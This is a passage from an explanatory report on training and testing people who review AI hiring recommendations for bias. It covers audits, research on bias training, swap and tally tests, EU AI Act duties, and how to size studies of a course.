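An employer can then pass the results back to individual reviewers. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a display that showed a measure of an AI's ethnic bias beside its recommendation. Forty-eight people without relevant expertise made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with both the recommendations and the display. Their decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the display than when they worked alone.

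That comparison combines the effect of the display with the effect of recommendations that the researchers had balanced to be fair. Adding the display to this kind of recommendation improved fairness only marginally. The researchers also generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment can't show whether accurate figures help people recognise which recommendations to reject.

If audits can find small biases and individual reviewers can't, there is little point in training every reviewer to look for small biases. The money might be better spent on audits. This is also a good reason not to make reviewers responsible for finding such biases.

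However, an audit tests only the features chosen for it. An audit of race and gender would not reveal that the software prefers cover letters written by one AI model, but a recruiter who wondered why so many similar letters scored well could ask for a test. An audit before launch would miss any bias that develops later. Trained staff can report suspicious streaks, strange rejections and changes after an update, even when they have too few cases to prove anything.

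People also have to decide what a measured gap means. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that someone overseeing a hiring system doesn't have to accept the provider's statistical definition of fairness. A recruiter who knows the job may be able to judge whether a requirement that explains the gap is necessary.

This defence of training holds only if staff recognise when their own experience is too limited and ask for records, and if the employer keeps those records. None of the experiments described here measured whether training makes staff do this. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers behind the resume experiment, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that she doesn't want to "place all the responsibility on people using AI". She argues that developers must also reduce the biases in their systems and that policy is needed.

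A recruiter who suspects bias could ask how many people from each group applied for a particular type of job over a given period, how many of them the AI recommended, and whether the software changed during that time. If the figures cover only 40 applicants, a balanced result is weak evidence that the software is fair.

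## Training people to recognise familiar and unfamiliar bias

The resume experiment by Wilson and colleagues included the implicit association test (IAT), which some employers already use in bias training. The test takes about five minutes. People sort words and pictures by pressing keys, and their speed indicates how closely they associate, for example, White people with high status. The researchers randomly assigned people to take the IAT before or after screening resumes, to test whether taking it first affected hiring choices.

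### A hint from the implicit association test

People who screened resumes before taking the implicit association test (IAT) favoured White candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among people who took the IAT first, this difference shrank or reversed. Their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs was about 13% higher, and their preference for Asian candidates for low-status jobs was 12.6% lower.

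The evidence for these shifts is mixed. The order of the tasks affected the difference between high-status and low-status jobs (p = .006), but none of the direct comparisons between pairs of groups was statistically significant. The 13% estimate could therefore be far from the true figure. People's IAT scores also did not help predict their choices. If the test had an effect, it probably came from reminding people about race and status just before they chose. The test may also have revealed what the study was about, which could have made people want to look fair.

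The result also doesn't show that the IAT helped people resist biased advice. The figures combine scenarios with every kind of AI advice and scenarios with none, and the significant effects Wilson and colleagues list don't include a change in how people responded to the AI. Suppose the test moved everyone slightly towards Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. People would then have followed an AI that favoured White candidates a little less, and one that favoured Black or Hispanic candidates a little more. Reminding people of a familiar stereotype could therefore make the effect of a reversed bias slightly worse.

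### What bias training has changed elsewhere

Other research gives little reason to expect much from changing people's IAT scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The studies tested ways to change people's automatic associations on many topics, mostly in one short session. Even the more successful methods typically changed the scores by less than 0.3 standard deviations.

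Behaviour changed even less. Methods that directly weakened an association changed behaviour by 0.10 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour. That analysis covered only 63 samples, and imprecise measures may have hidden a link. Even so, an employer can't treat a better IAT score as evidence of fairer hiring.

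Diversity training is a broader category, and its average effect is larger. Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training*, found an overall effect of 0.38 standard deviations across 260 samples. But the training affected what people knew and how they felt about the course more than it affected their attitudes and behaviour.

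People can also leave training with good intentions that they don't fully act on. Calvin Lai and Jaclyn Lisnek evaluated 251 sessions of a day-long course on implicit bias for American police officers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Diversity Training*, officers finished the course with strong intentions to use what they had learned, but a month later they had used it less than they intended.

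Some effects last longer. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) describes research by Bruneau and colleagues on blaming all Muslims for terrorism by a few. The most effective exercise had people reflect on how they didn't blame all White people for violence by a few, and it still reduced blame up to a year later. But the research dealt with one judgement about one group, and didn't measure decisions like hiring.

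Many courses are much less specific. *The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers*, a 2024 review of 77 studies, found that 67.5% of the training lacked specifics on how to address implicit prejudice or stereotyping.

### Why a list of known biases is not enough

A course could instead tell people exactly which biases to watch for. *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (Axt, Casola and Nosek, 2019) reports seven experiments that tested this kind of warning with more than 7,000 people. Participants chose applicants for an honour society and should have judged them only on their academic record, but the applicants also differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group.

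Asking people to avoid one of these biases reduced it slightly (r = .095, or about 0.19 standard deviations). The bias the researchers did not mention hardly changed (r = .006). Asking people to avoid many possible biases, or warning them about bias without naming a type, did not consistently help.

An earlier dissertation, *The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior* (Axt, 2017), found that pointing out the irrelevant characteristic reduced bias, but asking people to be fair did not. Again, awareness of one characteristic had no effect on bias about another. The two works may share some data, so they may not be independent evidence.

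The participants in these experiments were trying to control their own bias, and warnings may work differently when people are trying to notice bias in an AI's recommendations. But if they work the same way, a recruiter who learns that AI may favour White men for well-paid jobs will be no better at noticing software that favours women for those jobs, or that favours cover letters written by a particular AI model. Warning the recruiter about those biases too would help only until the software changed, and a warning about many biases may be less effective than a warning about one.

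Specific warnings are still useful when an employer knows how its software is biased. If an audit finds that the software marks down disabled applicants, the employer should tell its recruiters, but it shouldn't expect that warning to prepare them for a different bias.

### Decision rules that reduce several biases

Roy and colleagues looked for ways to reduce a bias without naming it. They held a contest in which social scientists submitted 30 exercises for reducing favouritism towards attractive people. The exercises had to take less than seven minutes and could not mention attractiveness. More than 20,000 people took part over four rounds.

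Each participant accepted or rejected 64 applicants to an honour society, some after completing an exercise. Each application showed a photo, two grade averages, an interview score and a rating for recommendation letters. Half the applicants were slightly better qualified than the rest. Participants who had done no exercise made the right decision about two thirds of the time, and they held attractive applicants to a lower standard.

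Most of the exercises had no measurable effect on either problem. For example, telling people that they would have to justify a decision didn't help, nor did teaching them about the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see other people's biases more easily than one's own. A modified IAT that repeatedly paired "qualified candidate" with "select" didn't help either, which is another reason to be cautious about the IAT result in the resume experiment.

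Four exercises worked well enough to reach the later rounds. The table shows their average effects, in standard deviations, in the three rounds that tested only attractiveness. Sensitivity means how well people told better applicants from worse ones.

| Exercise | Change in sensitivity | Change in favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Accept applicants who meet two of three given standards | +1.35 | −0.23 |
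| Accept applicants who are above average overall, using averages supplied | +1.04 | −0.23 |
| Practise on 32 applicants with feedback | +0.19 | −0.10 |
| Estimate the averages and write your own rule | No measurable change | −0.16 |

The third round tested whether the exercises could reduce two biases at once. In this round, 2,006 Democrats and Republicans saw each applicant's photo and political party. Without an exercise, people's threshold was 0.36 lower for applicants from their own party and 0.08 lower for attractive applicants. With the two-out-of-three rule, these gaps fell to 0.07 and 0.01, although the rule mentioned neither bias. People who wrote their own rule reduced their political bias but not their bias towards attractive applicants.

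The rules also worked in the fourth round, among 2,162 people who said they had hiring experience. But the researchers had designed the applications, so they could supply standards that separated good applicants from bad ones. Employers rarely know so precisely what predicts success in a job, and a badly chosen rule could disadvantage a group. Participants also made their decisions straight after the exercise and had no AI advice.

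Even so, a clear rule about qualifications reduced two biases that it didn't mention, while a warning reduced only the bias it named. Training for unfamiliar bias should therefore teach people a procedure they can follow without knowing which bias to look for.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One such procedure is to hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewer has made a provisional choice and written down the reason. The reviewer should decide which qualifications matter before reading any resumes. Roy and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Uhlmann and Cohen in which adults who committed to hiring criteria in advance no longer discriminated by gender in a mock hiring task.

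That study did not involve AI advice. In the pathology experiment described earlier, people made their own estimates before seeing the AI's and still moved about halfway towards them. Judging first therefore doesn't remove the AI's influence, and we can't tell from that experiment whether judging first reduces it.

Recording a provisional choice before seeing the AI's advice provides useful evidence. Suppose a recruiter changes 12 provisional choices after seeing the advice, and 11 of the changes favour men. The recruiter may have good reasons for each change, but the pattern is worth investigating.

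### A swap exercise for a high-status job

A reviewer can also run a small paired-resume audit by swapping the candidates' identities and asking the AI again. None of the training experiments above taught this, so teaching it to reviewers is a proposal.

Suppose a trainee is hiring a sales engineer, one of the high-status jobs in the resume experiment. The trainee has four made-up resumes, A to D, with similarly strong work histories. Resumes A and B have the names Jamal Washington and Leroy Jefferson and mention a Black student union. Resumes C and D have the names Todd Miller and Brent O'Brien and mention a student union. The AI recommends A and B.

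The recommendation could reflect the work histories or the candidates' apparent race, so the trainee runs the test twice more without changing the work histories.

| Run | Histories A and B | Histories C and D | AI recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original resumes | Black names and memberships | White names and memberships | A and B |
| New names from the same groups | Black names and memberships | White names and memberships | A and B |
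| Names and memberships swapped | White names and memberships | Black names and memberships | C and D |

The second run checks whether the AI changes its recommendations whenever any name changes. It doesn't, so the change in the third run is more informative. The AI now recommends the candidates with the two work histories it had rejected, and the only difference is that these candidates now appear to be Black. If it had recommended A and B again, their work histories would have been the better explanation. If it had recommended one candidate from each pair, the trainee would need more tests.

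An AI that picked two candidates at random would favour the same racial group in all three runs less than 1% of the time. The result is therefore strong evidence about these four resumes, but not about other jobs or names. The trainee should repeat the exercise with new resumes and with a low-status job such as usher, where the preference might disappear or reverse.

The exercise works equally well for familiar and reversed bias, because the trainee doesn't have to guess which group the AI favours. It can also test less obvious features, such as the order of the candidates or which AI model wrote their cover letters. But it can only detect a preference for something the trainee thought to swap. Some swaps also change a candidate's qualifications, such as swapping a language that is useful in the job.

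To check an AI for bias, it is better to show it candidates side by side than to ask it to score each one separately. An abstract reprinted in National Affairs' *mixed impressions* describes a test based on the idea that direct comparisons reveal more implicit bias than separate ratings. The test found widespread stereotypes in eight models that developers had trained to avoid such bias.

Comparing candidates may also make people's own choices fairer. Axt and Lai's *Reducing Discrimination* describes an experiment in which people choosing a partner for an academic competition favoured men when they saw candidates one at a time, but not when they saw a man and a woman together.

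Recruiters should use made-up resumes in a test version of the software to avoid altering real applications. If there is no test version, the employer could ask the supplier to run the swaps. Imagining the swap is a poor substitute because it can't show how the AI would respond.

### Tallies by group and role

Swapping requires access to the software, but reviewers can keep a tally using only its recommendations. For each type of job, they record how many people from each group the AI considered and how many it recommended, and the employer combines their records.

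A tally by race and gender will not reveal bias based on other traits, so reviewers could also look through the rejected applications now and then to see what they have in common. If many came from one college, reviewers could count how many of that college's graduates the AI accepts and rejects in a new batch. The original batch can't confirm the suspicion because the pattern may be due to chance.

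Tallies for individual reviewers are also a proposal. The closest test is an experiment by Daish and colleagues, in which adding a display of the AI's ethnic bias made parole decisions only marginally fairer.

Making groups more visible can also change people's choices. Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Feng and colleagues in which people who first sorted candidates into groups, for example by gender or university, made more diverse selections without lowering the average competence of those selected. Sorting candidates this way may be useful when diversity is the goal, but a more diverse selection doesn't show that people have learned to recognise bias.

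### Practice with familiar, reversed and invented biases

Trainees could practise these procedures on four kinds of case. In the first, the AI's bias matches a stereotype, such as favouring men for management jobs. In the second, it runs against the stereotype. In the third, the bias involves invented groups, such as favouring graduates of one made-up college over those of another. In the fourth, the AI has no bias, although a few of its recommendations may look biased by chance.

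The training uses invented groups because trainees have no stereotypes about them. Someone who notices that the AI favours one made-up college must have compared the recommendations, because they have no experience of the college to draw on. Each case needs enough recommendations for a careful person to detect the bias. After each answer, the trainer should say whether the AI was biased and show how a swap or a tally would have revealed it.

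This combination is another proposal. In the contest, practising with feedback had much smaller effects than following a clear rule, which is a reason not to rely on practice alone. The participants were also learning to judge applicants, not an AI.

The unbiased cases are essential because they show whether trainees have learned to recognise bias or only to suspect it. Suppose a trainee sees ten cases of each kind and reports bias in the number of cases shown below.

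| | Familiar bias | Reversed bias | Invented bias | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| After course 1 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| After course 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

After course 1, the trainee finds 23 of the 30 biases, up from 13, but also reports bias in six of the ten fair cases, up from two. Sensitivity to reversed bias (d′) stays at about 0.3, so the course has mostly made the trainee more suspicious. After course 2, the trainee finds slightly fewer biases in total, but d′ for reversed bias rises to about 1.4 and false alarms do not increase.

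### False alarms and rejected candidates

A false alarm can harm a candidate if it leads the reviewer to reject someone the AI was right to recommend. This can happen even when the AI is biased. Suppose it considers 1,000 White and 1,000 equally qualified Black applicants, and recommends 500 of the White applicants and 480 of the Black applicants. If the bias works in only one direction, only 20 of the 500 White applicants were recommended because of it.

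If a reviewer tries to compensate by rejecting 20 recommended White applicants at random, on average about 19 of them would have been recommended whatever their race. The totals would be equal, but the 20 Black applicants who lost out would still have no interview. Taking a second look at rejected Black applicants would be more useful, as long as the reviewer judges them by the same standards as everyone else.

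Axt and Lai explain why balanced totals can hide poor decisions. In their example, 50 men and 50 women apply for 50 internships, and half of each group is well qualified. The company judges 60% of applicants correctly. Three quarters of its mistakes about men help them, while three quarters of its mistakes about women harm them. It therefore hires 35 men and 15 women. (These totals follow from the percentages in the paper, whose own tables contain an arithmetic error.)

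The company could reduce this gap in two ways. It could judge 92% of applicants correctly while its mistakes remained just as lopsided, and it would then reject four well-qualified people. Or it could still judge only 60% correctly but make less lopsided mistakes, with 55% of those about men helping them and 55% of those about women harming them. It would then reject 20 well-qualified people. In both cases, it would hire 27 men and 23 women.

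Two exercises in the contest made people less accurate. One gave them a complicated rule with some room for judgement. In the second round, it almost eliminated favouritism towards attractive applicants, but accuracy fell from 67.8% to 64.5%, or about two more mistakes per 64 applicants. The other asked people to judge applicants by the single qualification they considered most important, and accuracy fell to 65.0%.

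Reviewers who suspect bias should slow down before they overrule anyone. In eight experiments with 7,921 people, Axt and Lai found that giving people more time reduced their mistakes but not how unevenly those mistakes fell on different groups. Asking people not to favour a particular group spread the mistakes more evenly but did not reduce their number. Doing both reduced both problems. The participants had no AI advice, but the results suggest that a warning about biased software should come with enough time to read the resumes again.

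### Finding unexpected associations automatically

Trainers also need examples of biases that nobody has thought to put on a list. Software could help to find them. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, had three language models write thousands of short stories about people of different genders, races and religions in 87 places, such as schools. They then searched the stories for patterns in three steps:

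1. A language model listed each character's main traits, split combined descriptions into single traits, and checked the results. Other software grouped traits with similar meanings.
2. The researchers looked for traits that appeared more often for one group than for at least one other, and that were unevenly distributed by more than chance would usually produce.
3. A language model removed traits that were true by definition, such as "female" for a woman.

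The researchers checked samples by hand. In 50 stories, the first step found about 99% of the relevant traits, and 93% of the traits it listed were correct.

The method found several hundred associations for many of the groups. Some were familiar, but others were less expected, such as Black characters as entrepreneurs and women as "determined" in stories about economics. The results also depended on the instructions. When the researchers asked for stories about difficulties, Asian characters more often struggled to communicate.

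Some associations are not useful training cases. The researchers applied a 5% significance test to each trait, so testing 1,000 traits would produce about 50 false alarms even if the models treated every group alike. The method can also link one trait to several groups, because it compares each group with the one where the trait is rarest. For example, "nostalgic" was among the strongest associations for both White and Asian characters in stories about art and leisure. Trainers should therefore check any association on a new set of stories.

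A trait in a story also doesn't show that a model would make a biased hiring decision. To find out, an employer could adapt the method to the AI summaries some recruiters already get. It would have its own model summarise made-up candidates who differ only by group, and compare the descriptions. If the model called women "supportive" and men "strategic" for the same work history, a swap test could show whether this affected its recommendations. The employer could then use confirmed biases in staff training.

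This proposed use has an important gap because Pan and colleagues chose the groups in advance. Their method can find unexpected traits but not unexpected groups. It would not reveal that software favours graduates of one college unless someone had included colleges in the search. Recruiters who notice odd patterns in rejected applications could suggest groups to add.

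## What the law requires of training, and how to test a course

Under European Union law, employers that use AI must support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to show that training changes anyone's decisions. An employer that wants to know whether its course works has to design its own test.

### The general duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and to deployers, which use them at work. An employer that buys hiring software is a deployer. From February 2025, both had to do what they could to ensure that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy, but the Act did not define "sufficient".

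The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They still have to consider what their staff already know, how those staff will use the system and whom it will affect. A recruiter who screens thousands of applicants should therefore need different training from a colleague who uses a chatbot to polish advertisements. According to the regulation's introductory text, the old duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular.

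The duty is weaker than before, but authorities can enforce it. Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, quotes guidance that the European Commission updated on the day the amendment took effect. National authorities have been able to supervise and penalise employers under Article 4 since 2 August 2026, and they are more likely to act when a lack of training has contributed to an incident. Under the guidance, employers also need no certificate and can keep an internal record of training instead. In the 2025 version, *AI Literacy*, the Commission warned that having staff read a system's instructions may not be enough. An employer could probably comply by running a sensible course and recording who attended, even if nobody made better decisions afterwards.

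### Extra duties for hiring systems

Hiring software also falls under stricter rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts resumes among its examples of high-risk AI. Such software remains high-risk even when a person makes the final decision, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), which describes the Commission's draft guidelines.

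Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider builds the system. Overseers must be able to interpret and override its output, as described earlier. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to notice when the system behaves unexpectedly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that they must also be able to halt it, for example with a stop button.

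The article requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, not that they avoid it. A provider could warn about it on every screen, and reviewers could read the warning and still accept just as much wrong advice. Warning European professionals that their AI discriminated, for example, did not seem to make them rely on it less.

Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring skilled reviewers, but the article sets no test of competence. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* has the full wording.

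| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies to hiring systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Support staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| 14 | Mainly providers | Make effective human oversight possible | From 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployers | Choose competent, trained overseers with authority and support | From 2 December 2027 |

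The 2026 amendment delayed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 by 16 months, but some news coverage still gives the old date of August 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) gave employers that date a month after the amendment took effect.

Many employers may have until after December 2027 to comply. If their hiring system was already on the market or in use before then, the high-risk rules will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. An employer that builds its own AI agent to sift resumes may count as a provider as well, and would then have to meet the design duties in Article 14.

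Employers don't yet have official guidance on how to meet these duties. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 covered only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, writes of the requirement for a competent human overseer that "Nobody says how exactly to do that or enforce it." The Act does require national governments to set penalties for breaking its rules, but she is right that nobody has specified how to meet the requirement.

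### Using sensitive data to look for bias

The amendment also adds Article 4a, which allows deployers of high-risk systems, including employers, to process sensitive personal data, such as applicants' ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The article doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. Deployers that do may process such data only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

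An employer in the EU should therefore start with swap tests on made-up resumes, which need no sensitive data about real people. It could tally real applicants by ethnicity only if those tests could not answer its question, such as how the software treats the people who actually apply.

### Public frameworks outside the EU

*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) reports that only the EU has a binding literacy duty of this kind. The United Kingdom has a voluntary benchmark from Skills England, a government body, which sets out the technical, non-technical and ethical skills that workers need to use AI. The benchmark is also used to assess the short courses on a free government website, where people earn a digital badge for finishing a course. The badge shows that someone completed an approved course, which is weaker evidence than a record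 of how well they spot bad advice.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Velasco and colleagues point out that it never uses the term "AI literacy" but calls for risk training suited to each person's duties. The framework also calls for organisations to assess operators' proficiency with a system and to evaluate the system itself for bias, and it lets them choose the methods.

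Bias fits most naturally under the British benchmark's ethical skills, which each worker should have, while NIST treats it mainly as something for the organisation to measure in its software. NIST's approach suits small biases better, because no individual reviewer sees enough cases to detect them. Neither framework sets a standard for how often a worker should catch wrong output.

Velasco and colleagues propose a more specific, three-level scheme for the EU. Everyone would learn about general risks such as bias and made-up facts. People who use AI in their jobs would also learn to interpret and verify its output, and overseers of high-risk systems would learn to detect bias and decide when to override the system. Employers would assess the overseers' competence at least once a year and whenever the system changed.

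The researchers found no published evidence that any literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. They note that the existing validated tests of AI literacy are designed for students and the general public. They advise governments not to introduce certificates until a good test exists, because a certificate would make untested courses look rigorous. The advice is sensible, but an employer choosing a course now can't wait for an official test.

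### Choosing the cases

A useful way to test a course is to have reviewers decide cases with known answers. Self-ratings of AI literacy are easier to collect, but they are a poor guide to how well people judge AI.

A hospital can take these cases from its records. A bank can use past loans, although it knows the outcomes only for applicants it lent to. A personnel department can write applications that clearly meet or fail the job's stated requirements. For example, the AI might recommend a nurse whose licence has expired. Such cases test whether reviewers catch plain errors, but not whether they choose well between two qualified people.

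Where possible, the wrong advice should come from mistakes the employer's own software has made, because invented mistakes may be much easier or much harder to spot than real ones.

The employer also has to decide how often the AI should be wrong in the test. If it is wrong 10% of the time at work, a realistic test would need 100 cases to include ten wrong recommendations. A test with ten wrong recommendations out of 40 is more practical, but reviewers may notice that the AI is worse than usual and check it more carefully. Their over-reliance would then look lower than it is at work. The comparison between trained and untrained staff should be more reliable, because both groups would face the same cases.

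Reviewers shouldn't be able to hand the test to another AI. McClune describes a news report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do it. The employer should also tell staff that managers will see only group results, because the freelancers in Almog's experiment followed AI advice less when an evaluator could see them do it.

### Testing for unfamiliar bias

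The test also needs series of recommendations that contain biases different from those in the course. If the course uses software that favours men and software that favours graduates of a made-up college, the test could use software that marks down disabled applicants and software that prefers a certain style of cover letter. A reviewer who finds these has learned a method for finding bias rather than only the two examples from the course.

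The test designer should choose these biases before the course begins and keep them secret from the trainers, who might otherwise mention them. Some of the series should have no bias, so that the employer can count false alarms.

### Comparing trained and untrained staff

To find out what the course achieved, the employer needs a control group that hasn't taken it. The Lahore trials described earlier lacked one, so they could not show whether 20 hours of training had helped the doctors.

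The employer can randomly choose half its reviewers to take the new course, while the rest have only their usual training. Giving no training to people who oversee real decisions would be hard to justify, particularly once Article 26 applies. Both groups then take the test at the same time.

Both groups should take the test again after about six months, with new cases, to see whether any benefit has lasted. The control group should not take the new course until after this second test, so that the employer can still compare the two groups.

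Assigning individuals to the course at random works best, but colleagues may tell each other what they learned, which would make the course look less effective. An employer can avoid this by randomly assigning whole teams instead, but it will then need more people, because members of a team tend to work in similar ways.

When the AI model changes, the employer should first run the old test cases through the new version. If the new model gets most of the previously wrong cases right, those cases no longer show how staff would handle its mistakes, and the employer has to find new cases that the model gets wrong. The employer can then retest a sample of reviewers, and needs a control group only if it also wants to know whether the course still helps.

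### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Suppose the test gives these results, in which the course appears to have reduced over-reliance from 50% to 40%:

| | Usual training | New course |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 50% | 40% |
| Followed right advice | 85% | 80% |
| Appropriate responses if the AI is right 60% of the time | 71% | 72% |
| Appropriate responses if the AI is right 90% of the time | 81.5% | 78% |

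The bottom two rows combine the first two, weighted by how often the AI is right at work. If 90 of 100 recommendations are right and 10 are wrong, the course leads a reviewer to reject one more of the wrong ones but also 4.5 more of the right ones. The reviewer makes more mistakes overall, so the employer should want this course only if following wrong advice does at least 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That may be true when the mistake is a missed cancer, but it is less likely when choosing whom to interview.

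With these results, the course does as much good as harm when the AI is right two thirds of the time, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. An employer that looked only at the first row would have recommended the course however accurate the AI was.

### How many people a test needs

Small tests can easily miss a real improvement. If every decision were independent, the number needed in each group would be approximately:

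n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two groups follow wrong advice. The 7.85 comes from the 5% standard and 80% target used earlier. For a fall from 50% to 40%, the formula gives 385 decisions per group. A slightly more careful version gives 388, so the employer should plan for about 390.

The test can use fewer than 390 people per group, because each person can make several decisions. But one person's decisions are not independent. Some people follow wrong advice much more readily than others, so a person's tenth decision provides less new information than a first decision by someone else. The number of decisions required is therefore the number needed if all were independent, multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of decisions per person and r is the correlation between one person's decisions.

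With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The employer needs about 390 × 2.8 = 1,092 decisions per group, or about 110 people per group and 220 in total. All ten decisions must involve wrong advice, because over-reliance cannot be measured when the advice is right. Each person therefore has to judge cases with right advice in addition to these ten.

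Making the test longer helps less and less:

| Wrong recommendations per person | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 390 |
| 5 | 140 |
| 10 | 110 |
| 20 | 94 |
| 40 | 86 |

The number of people needed per group never falls below 78, however long the test is. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, which the employer should check in a small trial run. If the correlation were 0.4, a test with ten wrong recommendations would need about 180 people per group.

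The number of people needed depends even more on the size of the effect. If each person sees ten wrong recommendations and the correlation is 0.2, about 26 people per group would be enough to detect a fall from 50% to 30%, but detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take about 440 per group. The Estonian trial of a four-minute text had 36 students, who each saw four wrong recommendations. By the same calculation, it could reliably have detected only a fall of about 30 percentage points or more.

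The employer also needs enough cases with right advice to show that the course didn't make people less likely to follow it. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a real one. If both groups actually follow 85% of right advice, a test with 110 people per group and ten right recommendations per person would probably rule out a fall of more than about 6 percentage points. Whether a fall of that size is acceptable depends on how often the AI is right.

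Testing everyone before the course as well would let the employer adjust for how readily each person followed wrong advice at the start. If that tendency is stable, an earlier test with ten similar cases would roughly halve the number of people needed, to about 55 per group.

### What a small employer can do

Few employers have 220 people who review AI recommendations, or even 110, but smaller employers could pool their results. Ten employers with 22 reviewers each would have enough people if each randomly assigned 11 to the course and all used the same test. Comparing trained and untrained staff within each employer would keep differences between employers from distorting the result.

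A trade association or the software supplier could organise a shared test. The supplier already has many customers using the same system, but it would also benefit from a good result, so the employers should agree in advance how to analyse the scores. They would only need to share anonymous results. The test cases can use made-up applicants, which avoids the ban in Article 4a on passing sensitive data to other parties. The amended Article 4 also directs the Commission and national governments to help small firms in particular, and offering the test for free would be a good way to do so.

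An employer with five reviewers and no partners can't measure the effect of a course, but it can choose one that has worked in a controlled trial on similar decisions. It can also give its reviewers a short test and discuss the wrong recommendations that most of them missed. It shouldn't use such a test to pass or fail individuals, because someone who follows five out of ten wrong recommendations might follow anywhere from about 19% to 81% of them over many more cases.
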